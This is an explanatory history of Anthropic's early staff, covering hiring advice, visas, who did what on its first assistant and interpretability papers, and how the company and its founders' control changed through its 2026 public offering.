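A software developer with almost no knowledge of machine learning asked on the EA Forum how far they were from being useful. Jones thought that someone who knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability would need the equivalent of a few months' full-time study before a lack of machine-learning knowledge no longer kept them from a job as a machine-learning engineer. People without the mathematics would need longer, and how long was harder to predict, because he thought people differ more in how easily they learn mathematics than in how easily they learn machine learning.

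A few months is much less time than a doctorate takes, but it is still a long time for someone with a job and a family. Jones had been a machine-learning researcher as well as a quantitative trader, so he already had relevant experience when he made the change he was recommending.

The advice in Jones's post suited people who were already excellent engineers better than ordinary ones who wanted to become excellent. He had meant to publish a companion piece on how to reach the required standard, but the subject turned out to be much harder than he expected, so he recommended a guide by 80,000 Hours instead. An engineer with more than five years' experience complained that the guide seemed to be for people who had never worked in software.

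### Location and visas

Anthropic's answers about remote work differed between the two forums. On LessWrong, Anthropic told a reader who had found nothing about it in the job listings that working in person was "required", and that the listings would say so from the new year. On the EA Forum, Jones said that staff should spend at least 25 per cent of their time each month in San Francisco. Anthropic slightly preferred people who could be there full time, but would readily set that preference aside for a promising candidate.

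The company may have relaxed its rule between the two answers, or the LessWrong reply may have been a shorter statement of the same policy. The difference was large in practice, because under the EA Forum version an engineer could live in another American city and travel in for about one week in four. Neither version allowed fully remote work, so neither would have helped the parent who could only work from home.

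Jones admitted that the rule "certainly loses us some talent", but he thought the benefits to the company's culture had been worth it so far. He had also noticed that most of the difficulty with remote colleagues came from time zones, so Anthropic might do better to ask for a similar time zone than for presence in the office.

Anthropic offered to sponsor visas, but this did not guarantee that a hire would get one or could start soon. In early 2022 Jones published advice on the EA Forum about the H-1B, a common American work visa for skilled staff. Companies had to enter candidates in a lottery held once a year, at the end of March. About one in three won, and they had to wait another six months before starting work. An engineer who accepted a job in December 2021 and needed this visa could not have started until the autumn of 2022. Other visas were available to people with exceptional records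 and to citizens of a few countries, including Australia and Canada.

Anthropic's status as a for-profit company, even one with a public-benefit duty, made this harder. Non-profit research organisations could hire on H-1B visas without entering the lottery, but Anthropic could not. Jones noted that several people had joined OpenAI without the lottery when it was a charity, and he believed Redwood Research was hiring the same way. Anthropic was therefore competing for foreign engineers with at least one safety group that could hire them much sooner.

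A self-taught web programmer on LessWrong wrote that people in AI safety had called the problem an emergency for years, yet nobody seemed able to help unless they were among the top one per cent of programmers, lived in the Bay Area and were in the right place at the right time. Jones partly addressed the need for contacts by giving the Women in Machine Learning list his email address and encouraging anyone unsure about applying to write to him. This could not help people who lacked the skills or were unable to move.

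### Whether other groups wanted the same people

Jones wrote that several other safety organisations, which he did not name, had told him they felt the same shortage. A Cohere employee, commenting in a personal capacity, supported this by saying that such engineers were a major bottleneck for the company's growing safety team.

OpenAI's alignment team had made much the same argument a year earlier. In an October 2020 recruiting post, Paul Christiano wrote that GPT-3 was similar enough to more advanced AI that his team could work on real alignment problems without relying on speculation. But he wanted researchers as much as engineers, while Jones put engineers first. Christiano's team could use models and infrastructure that others at OpenAI had built, but Anthropic had to build its own, which probably explains much of the difference.

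Redwood Research, which had ten staff in October 2021, needed a different kind of person. Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*, expected its main difficulty to be finding people who could lead and carry out machine-learning projects and reason about which alignment problems to work on. He also feared running out of good projects, because the theory behind them was underdeveloped. At the time, Redwood was modifying an existing language model so that it would never continue a story with someone getting injured, a much smaller engineering task than training a large model from scratch.

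On 29 November, the day Jones wrote to the Women in Machine Learning list, *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles* (Jack R and Bill Zito, 2021) ranked Redwood's vacancies by how much the organisation wanted more applications. A generalist came first, and research and engineering staff second. The ranking is only weak evidence against Jones's claim of a wider shortage, because Redwood may have had plenty of technical candidates after the rush of applications for its training course and still found few who were good enough.

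Like Anthropic, DeepMind wanted engineers for its safety work, but its adverts separated research from engineering more than Anthropic's, which presented the two jobs as nearly the same. In 2022, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* listed research scientist and research engineer as different positions on the Alignment team.

The clearest contrast is with the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI and which worked mainly on theory. In its *Early 2022 hiring round*, it looked for people who could design algorithms, prove theorems and make vague concepts precise. It also wanted them to have thought a lot about alignment, especially for very powerful systems, something Jones had treated as optional. A mathematician who had never worked on a large codebase could have been a strong candidate there but would have struggled with Jones's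 test. Applicants had a two-hour remote interview and a full day on site, followed where possible by a longer trial. The centre preferred people who could work in Berkeley but would discuss remote arrangements with great candidates, and it offered full-time salaries of $150,000 to $400,000.

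## How was the work divided among the first staff?

Jones told engineers that Anthropic did not sharply separate their work from research. Readers can check this against the company's first two papers, one on a general assistant and one on interpretability, which each end with a statement of what their authors did.

### Training an assistant

Amanda Askell and her colleagues wanted a helpful, honest and harmless model that could assist people with any text task. Askell developed this three-part definition. The team did not claim to have built such a model, but planned to try the simplest methods first and measure how well each worked as models grew.

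They used seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. Every model trained on 400 billion tokens. Anthropic trained the largest, which was about 30 per cent of GPT-3's size, within a year of incorporating. Training it took 1.2 × 10²³ operations, a little under two-fifths of the computing used to train GPT-3.

The simplest method was a prompt, a text placed before the user's question. Jared Kaplan and Catherine Olsson wrote 14 imaginary conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant is always polite and accurate. A model given these conversations tends to continue in the same manner. The staff then wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and checked which answer the models favoured. The prompt improved the scores, and larger models did better with it. They did better even on the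 questions about harm, although the assistant in the 14 conversations never refuses a dangerous request.

Deep Ganguli measured how often the models produced toxic text. Without the prompt, larger models were more toxic. The prompt reduced toxicity, and when the opening words were toxic, it helped the larger models most.

Safety researchers often worry that training or prompting a model to behave well will make it less capable, a loss they call an "alignment tax". The smaller models wrote worse Python code with the prompt, presumably because it confused them, but the two largest wrote better code. Models of every size lost a little accuracy on a test of guessing the last word of a passage.

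The team also asked workers on Mechanical Turk to chat with two models at once and choose the better reply, which produced about 6,000 comparisons. Ratings rose steadily with model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, but workers preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion one only 55 per cent of the time. Askell and colleagues blamed the workers' brief instructions and their incentive to finish quickly. Their explanation is plausible, given how closely OpenAI's Reflection team had supervised its raters.

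The rest of the paper is about preference models, the models that score answers in RLHF. A preference model learns from pairs of answers by reducing this loss:

L = log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good))

Here r_good and r_bad are the scores for the better and worse answers. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the better answer scores two points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so training raises the better answer's score relative to the worse one's.

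Anna Chen compared this method with imitation, in which a model learns to copy good answers. Preference models did much better than imitation when answers could be ranked from worse to better, as with summaries, but had little advantage when answers were either right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests.

Human comparisons are expensive, so Yuntao Bai first trained the models on existing judgements. He used 5.8 million pairs of answers from the question site Stack Exchange, 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments and 1.4 million Wikipedia passages before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism. For models with more than about a billion parameters, this made the next stage of training much more efficient, even when that stage used only 500 pairs.

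The method worked better when Bai replaced the rankings with the labels "good" and "bad". With 500 final pairs, the labels improved accuracy over the rankings by about five percentage points on average. The team suspected that a model that had learned one detailed ranking had to unlearn it before learning another, and a small experiment with made-up symbols supported this.

The paper stops before the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF. By the end of 2021, Anthropic had published the groundwork for RLHF but had not published an assistant trained with it.

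### Taking small models apart

Four people developed the theory in the interpretability paper: Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson, Neel Nanda and Chris Olah. Elhage and colleagues write that the four contributions cannot be fully separated, but they give examples. Elhage found signs that some neurons delete information left by earlier parts of a model. Olsson examined dozens of neurons and attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. Nanda improved the group's understanding of how heads work together, and Olah developed the basic ideas and wrote the first draft.

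"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studied models with at most two layers, which contained only attention heads. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each of which also contains an MLP that processes each token separately.

A model with no layers predicts the next token from the current one alone, so it can at best learn which token usually follows, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a model with one layer, each attention head can also use information from an earlier token. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied tokens that had already appeared.

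This analysis explained an odd kind of mistake. A head in a one-layer model handles three tokens in two separate steps, roughly like this:

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c)

Suppose a head has learned the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The earlier token is "keep", the current one is "in" or "at", and the possible next one is "mind" or "bay". The head links "keep" to "in" and "at" in the first step, and to "mind" and "bay" in the second. Because neither step uses all three words together, the head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

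Two layers allow a more powerful mechanism, which the team called an induction head. A head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it. A head in the second layer then looks for a mark that matches the current token and copies the token that carries it. In the story about Mrs Pellworth, "Pellworth" carries the mark "Mrs", so when "Mrs" appears again, the induction head finds "Pellworth" and predicts it.

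The researchers tested this explanation on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still found the right places, even though random tokens lack the ordinary patterns of language. This is good evidence that the researchers had identified the mechanism.

After publication, the team found a bug in one of its software libraries. Because of the bug, one diagram had shown too little interaction between the heads in the two-layer model. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that looked several tokens back. The main explanation still held. A bigger limitation was that the team had made little progress in understanding MLP layers, which contain about two-thirds of an ordinary transformer's parameters.

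### What had to exist first

The assistant experiments depended on a chain of earlier work:

1. **The cluster.** Tom Henighan and Nova DasSarma kept the company's machines running reliably.
2. **The text.** Ben Mann led the collection of training data with Danny Hernandez, who studied its quality. About 55 per cent was filtered web text, 32 per cent was books and 10 per cent was Python code.
3. **The training system.** Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish led this work. Nicholas Joseph, Henighan and Andy Jones were core contributors, and McCandlish led the training of the models themselves.
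4. **Sampling.** Jones, Joseph and Mann built software to generate text from the finished models quickly.
5. **The chat interface.** Askell made the first mock-up, and Mann built most of the working version.

The prompt tests needed the first four steps, and the comparisons by human workers needed all five. Preference models also start as ordinary language models, so Chen and Bai could not train large preference models until someone had trained large language models to start from.

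Another experiment shows the order even more clearly, because it could not begin until the largest model was finished. The team wanted models to behave as if the prompt were present without having to include it every time. They ran the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, on a large amount of text with the prompt in front, and saved its 50 most likely next tokens at each point. They then trained models of every size to make the same predictions without the prompt.

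Infrastructure also limited what the team could study. To compare ways of recognising correct code, they collected about 500,000 Python functions and had each code model with up to 13 billion parameters write every function eight times, which gave them about four million attempts per model to test. They left out the largest model because generating its code would have taken too much computing.

The interpretability paper depended less on this system. Elhage made the models for the paper, and they are small enough for an outsider to train. Nanda, who wrote the open-source library TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic, says in its documentation that many important problems in the field need only a small model and an online notebook. But Elhage and colleagues wrote that experiments on large models had shaped their theory, and those experiments needed special software.

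Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described that software, Garcon, in a companion article. The usual tools cannot inspect a model that is spread over several computers. Garcon starts the model on as many chips as the model needs. The researcher picks a point inside the model and sends a short piece of code to read or change the numbers there. A researcher might, for example, set one neuron to zero to see how the predictions change. Garcon runs the code on all the chips together and collects the results.

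It can also process results before sending them back. To learn what a neuron responds to, a researcher might run millions of passages through the model and keep only the ten that activate the neuron most, which is far faster than returning every number.

Elhage built Garcon with help from Brown, McCandlish and Olah. It took only about 1,000 lines of code because it relied on the company's existing software for running models across many chips. By December 2021 the interpretability researchers were using it for nearly all their work, and other teams had begun using it. Nanda later modelled the main features of his library on Garcon, which he credited Elhage and Olah with building.

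### Who did what

The table combines the two contribution statements. "A" stands for the assistant paper and "I" for the interpretability paper. Research means developing theory, running experiments or writing tests of the models. Shared infrastructure means the cluster and the systems for training and sampling from the main models. Research tools include Garcon, the chat interface and the code for preference models.

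| Person | Came from | Research | Shared infrastructure | Research tools | Data and raters | Writing, feedback or advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | | | | | A, I |
| Amanda Askell | OpenAI | A | | A | A | A |
| Tom Brown | OpenAI | | A, I | I | | I |
| Jack Clark | OpenAI | | | | | A, I |
| Tom Henighan | OpenAI | A | A, I | | A | |
| Danny Hernandez | OpenAI | A | I | | A | I |
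| Nicholas Joseph | OpenAI | | A, I | | | I |
| Jared Kaplan | OpenAI | A | A, I | | | A, I |
| Ben Mann | OpenAI | A | A, I | A, I | A | A, I |
| Sam McCandlish | OpenAI | | A, I | I | | I |
| Kamal Ndousse | OpenAI | | A, I | | | |
| Chris Olah | OpenAI | I | | I | | A, I |
| Catherine Olsson | OpenAI | A, I | | I | A | |
| Yuntao Bai | Elsewhere | A | | A | A | A |
| Anna Chen | Elsewhere | A | | A | | A |
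| Tom Conerly | Elsewhere | | | | | I |
| Nova DasSarma | Elsewhere | | A, I | | | |
| Dawn Drain | Elsewhere | A | | | A | |
| Nelson Elhage | Elsewhere | I | A, I | I | | I |
| Deep Ganguli | Elsewhere | A | | | | A, I |
| Zac Hatfield-Dodds | Elsewhere | | A, I | | | I |
| Andy Jones | Elsewhere | | A, I | A | A | I |
| Jackson Kernion | Elsewhere | A | | | A | |
| Liane Lovitt | Elsewhere | | | | | I |
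| Neel Nanda | Elsewhere | I | | | | I |

Authors write these statements themselves and tend to credit one another generously, so the table is better evidence that someone took part in a task than of how much they did. The two statements also describe the same jobs differently. In one, Henighan and DasSarma managed the cluster together, while in the other Henighan managed it and DasSarma "also helped". The assistant paper lists Jones as a core contributor to the training system and Mann in a lesser role, while the interpretability paper lists them the other way round.

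The blanks are also unreliable. The interpretability statement credits most of the technical staff with work on the training system but names only 11 people. If Anthropic had about 24 technical staff, as Jones's survey suggests, at least two unnamed people must have helped. The interpretability paper lists no individual contributions for its authors Askell, Bai, Chen, Drain and Kernion, so some of them may have worked on the training system.

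With those limits in mind, the table shows that a larger share of the infrastructure staff than of the research staff came from OpenAI. Of the 14 people who did research, seven came from OpenAI and seven from elsewhere. Of the 12 who worked on shared infrastructure, eight came from OpenAI, which makes sense given Brown and Mann's work on GPT-3.

Former OpenAI staff, all of them co-founders, also led the main efforts. Kaplan led the assistant project, Olah led interpretability, and Brown, McCandlish and Kaplan led the work on the training system. But outside hires did much of the research under them. Four of the six core research contributors listed in the assistant paper came from outside OpenAI, and Elhage, an outside hire, is the first author of the interpretability paper.

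Brown and Dario Amodei knew the human-feedback method from OpenAI, but on the assistant paper Brown led infrastructure and Amodei advised. Kaplan, Bai and Chen ran the preference experiments, though none of them had co-written OpenAI's papers on human feedback.

### Whether researchers and engineers did different jobs

Five of the 12 people who worked on shared infrastructure also did research: Elhage, Henighan, Hernandez, Kaplan and Mann. The list could include Jones, who helped with the toxicity and code experiments, and McCandlish, who coordinated research with engineering. Both also contributed "especially important insights", according to the interpretability statement.

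The overlap between research and engineering is larger if building research tools counts as engineering. Ten of the 14 people who did research also worked on tools or shared infrastructure. Olah, for instance, wrote a program for making interactive diagrams, and Askell, a philosopher, helped build the chat interface. This supports Jones's claim that research at Anthropic involved serious engineering.

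There is less evidence of infrastructure staff moving into research. Brown, DasSarma, Hatfield-Dodds, Joseph and Ndousse worked on infrastructure, but neither statement lists research, as defined here, among their contributions. Both papers also mark core research and core infrastructure contributors separately. Of the five people marked for infrastructure on at least one paper, only Elhage and Mann are also marked for research. Joseph, at least, stayed with training, and was managing more than 40 people as its head when 80,000 Hours interviewed him in May 2024.

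A later Anthropic careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, describes a similar mixture. Researchers and engineers shared the title "Member of Technical Staff", and engineers were often the first authors of papers. But the company found that most applicants were strong in either research or engineering, and it designed its interviews accordingly. Jones was probably right that no formal barrier separated the jobs in 2021, but many people still specialised.

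The division between research projects was sharper. The statements list only Olsson as doing research on both papers, whereas 11 of the 12 infrastructure staff supported both. Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that some of his colleagues were excited about interpretability and others about learning from preferences or about policy. Anthropic had advertised itself that June as "a single cohesive team", a description that fit its infrastructure staff better than its researchers.

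## Did the first-year profile last as the company grew?

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, roughly 150 times as many as at the end of its first year. Its staff had doubled about every eight months on average. Even if all 14 people from OpenAI had stayed, they would have made up less than 0.3 per cent of the company.

Growth on that scale would have diluted the first-year mix whatever the founders wanted, so the totals aren't enough to tell whether they chose that mix or it resulted from the company being small and having no product. The later hires and the careers of the first staff are better evidence.

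### From 35 people to 5,300

Singh puts the staff at about 50 in the summer of 2022, and the New York Times reported 160 in July 2023. An organisation chart that The Information updated in November 2025 shows more than 2,000, up from roughly 300 in December 2023. The figures for the end of 2024 and September 2026 come from Anthropic's filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

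| Date | Employees | Multiple of the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | About 35 | |
| Summer 2022 | About 50 | 1.4 |
| July 2023 | 160 | 3.2 |
| December 2023 | Roughly 300 | 1.9 |
| End of 2024 | About 940 | 3.1 |
| November 2025 | More than 2,000 | At least 2.1 |
| September 2026 | About 5,300 | At most 2.7 |

Only about 940 people worked at Anthropic before the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its employees in September 2026 had joined since then.

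When a company grows this fast, press figures can be well out of date. In late August 2026, Fore (2026) wrote in Fortune that Anthropic had more than 2,500 employees, about half the number in the filing for 30 September, five weeks later. Fortune (2026) had already used the 2,500 figure in June, in an updated version of a February story, so it was probably out of date by August.

### What the new staff did

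All of these figures are totals. The best clues to what the newcomers did are senior appointments, spending and one former employee's memories.

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls starting a junior job in the autumn of 2022, when about forty people worked on two cramped floors in San Francisco's financial district. He had expected to help decide how Anthropic could use its models for good. By November he had found that the company had already made most of those decisions and was pursuing uses he considered boring, such as automating customer support. The revenue would help it raise more money, train bigger models and do more research.

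If Vendrov remembers the month correctly, Anthropic turned to commercial work before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, when Anthropic still had about 50 people. The 2021 staff was therefore research-heavy more because the company had no product than because it was small.

Nobody in the first-year records is known to have worked in sales or on a commercial product, but Anthropic's commercial side later became much larger. By 2026 the company had a chief product officer, a chief global affairs officer and a division called Labs, co-led by its former product chief. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*, reports that Anthropic also put $100 million into a network of more than 100 partners, including consulting firms such as Accenture.

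In infrastructure, too, Anthropic now needs people who know how to build data centres as well as people who can keep a cluster running. In 2021 Tom Henighan and Nova DasSarma looked after the computing cluster. In 2026 the company hired the former head of data-centre construction at Meta and the president of Microsoft's AI platform. According to EconoTimes, it spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of that year, almost three times what it spent on personnel.

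The Information's chart shows 64 people "with power" at Anthropic, including directors and outside overseers. That is nearly twice the company's entire staff in early 2022.

It is harder to tell whether the research staff kept their early mix of backgrounds. Andy Jones's survey of 24 technical staff found that nine had physics doctorates, but there seems to be no later survey for comparison. Physicists could still be common among Anthropic's researchers, even though they must be a far smaller share of the whole company.

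### Where the first staff went

All seven co-founders were still at Anthropic when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and The Week described them as leading the company. Their roles are close to their first-year work.

| Co-founder | Work in the first year | Post in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Chief executive and director |
| Daniela Amodei | President | President and chair of the board |
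| Tom Brown | Joint lead on the training system | Chief compute officer |
| Jack Clark | Policy advice on the papers | Head of public benefit |
| Jared Kaplan | Led the assistant project | Chief science officer |
| Sam McCandlish | Joint lead on the training system | Chief architect |
| Chris Olah | Led interpretability | Interpretability research |

Clark's job has probably changed the most. He used to be head of policy, and since March 2026 he has led the Anthropic Institute, an in-house think tank that studies AI. Daniela Amodei runs the company day to day and manages its executives, while her brother has only one direct report.

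Anthropic kept its seven founders for almost six years, which is unusual for a start-up, but they had strong reasons to stay. Each owned a stake worth billions of dollars and would have a say in controlling the company. Their example is a poor guide to how many other early employees stayed.

Less is public about those employees. Ben Mann was still at Anthropic in October 2026. Amanda Askell works on Claude's character, which continues her 2021 work on what an assistant should be like. Nicholas Joseph still led training in 2024.

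Neel Nanda is the clearest example of someone who left. Anthropic introduced him to interpretability, and he went on to lead DeepMind's interpretability team. There seems to be no public count of how many others have left.

More may leave now that they can sell their shares. Palazzolo raised this possibility in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the first day of trading, and it is too early to know whether it will happen.

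### The founders' special share

The co-founders' influence no longer depends on their share of the staff or even on how much of the company they own. Before the public offering, Anthropic arranged to issue a single Class F share to the Founder LLC, which the seven own. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, but no right to Anthropic's profits or value.

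With 50.1 per cent of the votes, the Founder LLC can pass a proposal that every other shareholder opposes. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't settle on a position, the special share's votes split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary Class A shares. A 70 to 30 split among those shareholders would then decide the result.

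With all seven founders in the Founder LLC, any four can outvote public shareholders. New stock does not dilute the special share. The founders keep their say in it even if they give away 98 per cent of their own shares, and each has pledged to give away 80 per cent.

The arrangement ends only when the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days, so five would have to leave first. If three remained, two of them could presumably control a majority of the general vote.

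The founders do not control the whole board, however. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors, and the special share controls the election of the other three. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support, and that the trust would run Anthropic once enough founders had left. He expects the founders to stay largely in charge indefinitely.

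Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. Mann presumably receives them too, because the filing does not list him as a co-founder. Henighan, Joseph and Catherine Olsson, who also came from OpenAI, have no part in the special share, nor do outside hires such as Nelson Elhage.

Former OpenAI staff thus became a tiny minority of the workforce, while seven of them secured lasting control of the company. That control protects the founders' ability to set the company's direction without requiring them to hire people like themselves.

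Paul Christiano, whose human-feedback team at OpenAI supplied none of the founding cohort, was also a trustee for a time. The Information's chart lists him as one, but he was no longer serving by October 2026, when Lichtenberg named the four current trustees.

### A second wave from OpenAI

Two well-known researchers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. One was Jan Leike, who had jointly led a team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He resigned in May, saying publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic later that month. He became a leader of its Alignment Science team.

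John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August. He said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He left after about six months, in February 2025, and joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati.

Leike and Schulman had a different background from most of the founding cohort, which was strongest in scaling and large language models. Leike co-wrote the 2017 human-feedback paper. Schulman led the development of proximal policy optimisation, the reinforcement-learning method that OpenAI used in its 2019 and 2020 papers on human feedback. He also led the work that turned OpenAI's language models into ChatGPT.

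Leike and Schulman therefore had the experience that was scarcest at Anthropic in 2021, but they arrived too late to fill that gap. By 2024 the company had been selling an assistant trained with human feedback for more than a year, so they brought their expertise and reputation to an established programme.

They also came individually, whereas most of the founding cohort had left OpenAI as a group over a few months. Leike's public reason for leaving was similar to the one later reports gave for the founders' departure, so disagreement over products and safety was still leading people to join Anthropic more than three years later.

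By 2026, OpenAI was one of several large companies Anthropic recruited from. Haranas lists co-founders of OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, among that year's senior hires. The Information found former OpenAI staff in various departments at Anthropic, so they no longer worked mainly in research and infrastructure.

### Early believers and later recruits

In the Fortune article *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. She spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. By her account, most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism.

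That description fits Nanda and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, but probably not the whole first-year staff. Jones treated concern about safety as optional for engineers, and by Daniela Amodei's account only some of the staff were effective altruists. A more cautious claim is that concern about safety was common among the first staff and shaped the company's purpose.

Staff already differed over that purpose before the hiring boom. Vendrov remembers someone saying at lunch that everybody was at Anthropic because they were worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some people thought the technology was "really cool" and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on.

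Vendrov warns that he is reconstructing the dialogue from memory and that emotional moments are easier to remember. The lunch suggests that both kinds of recruit were already at the company in late 2022 or early 2023, when it had at most a few hundred people, but one lunch can't show how many people held each view.

Money may have changed the balance since then. In 2021, joining Anthropic meant betting on an unknown company with no product, which would have put off many people who didn't care about its mission. By 2026, a recruit could expect shares in one of the world's most valuable companies. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's stock-based pay was $1.9 billion higher in the first half of that year than a year earlier, an increase nearly four times as large as the rise in cash pay.

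Long before the public offering, the company had tried to discourage people from joining for the money. When Vendrov was about to join, a recruiter asked whether he would pledge to donate two-thirds of his shares and said all the co-founders had done so. He agreed, though he wasn't sure whether the job depended on it. After the office brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder complained that this set the wrong tone and said he would have preferred rice and beans.

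By August 2026, Fore reported, Anthropic's leaders were worried about the effect of so much new wealth, and the company was reportedly raising the subject in its culture interviews with job candidates. That December, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) described Dario Amodei's request that recruits explain their choice to the companies they had rejected. He thought a rival would get sick of hearing the same reasons.

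Amodei said in February 2026 that he spent a third of his time, "maybe 40%", on the company's culture. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), quoting the Washington Post, reports that he writes essays and long internal memos and speaks to the whole staff twice a month in talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". The founders evidently want to preserve the early outlook, and the effort suggests they can't rely on recruitment alone to do it.

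Anthropic rejects the charge that it has abandoned its purpose. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained "true to our vision", and that it wanted AI companies to compete on safety and to prove that careful development could succeed commercially.

Nolan's evidence of internal strain comes from a few people, most of them former employees, who may be more critical than those who stayed. But some of the criticism is public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. He said the company was reckless to keep developing advanced AI. He objected to the company's direction, and later recruits can hardly be mainly responsible for that, since the people who led Anthropic in 2021 were still in charge.
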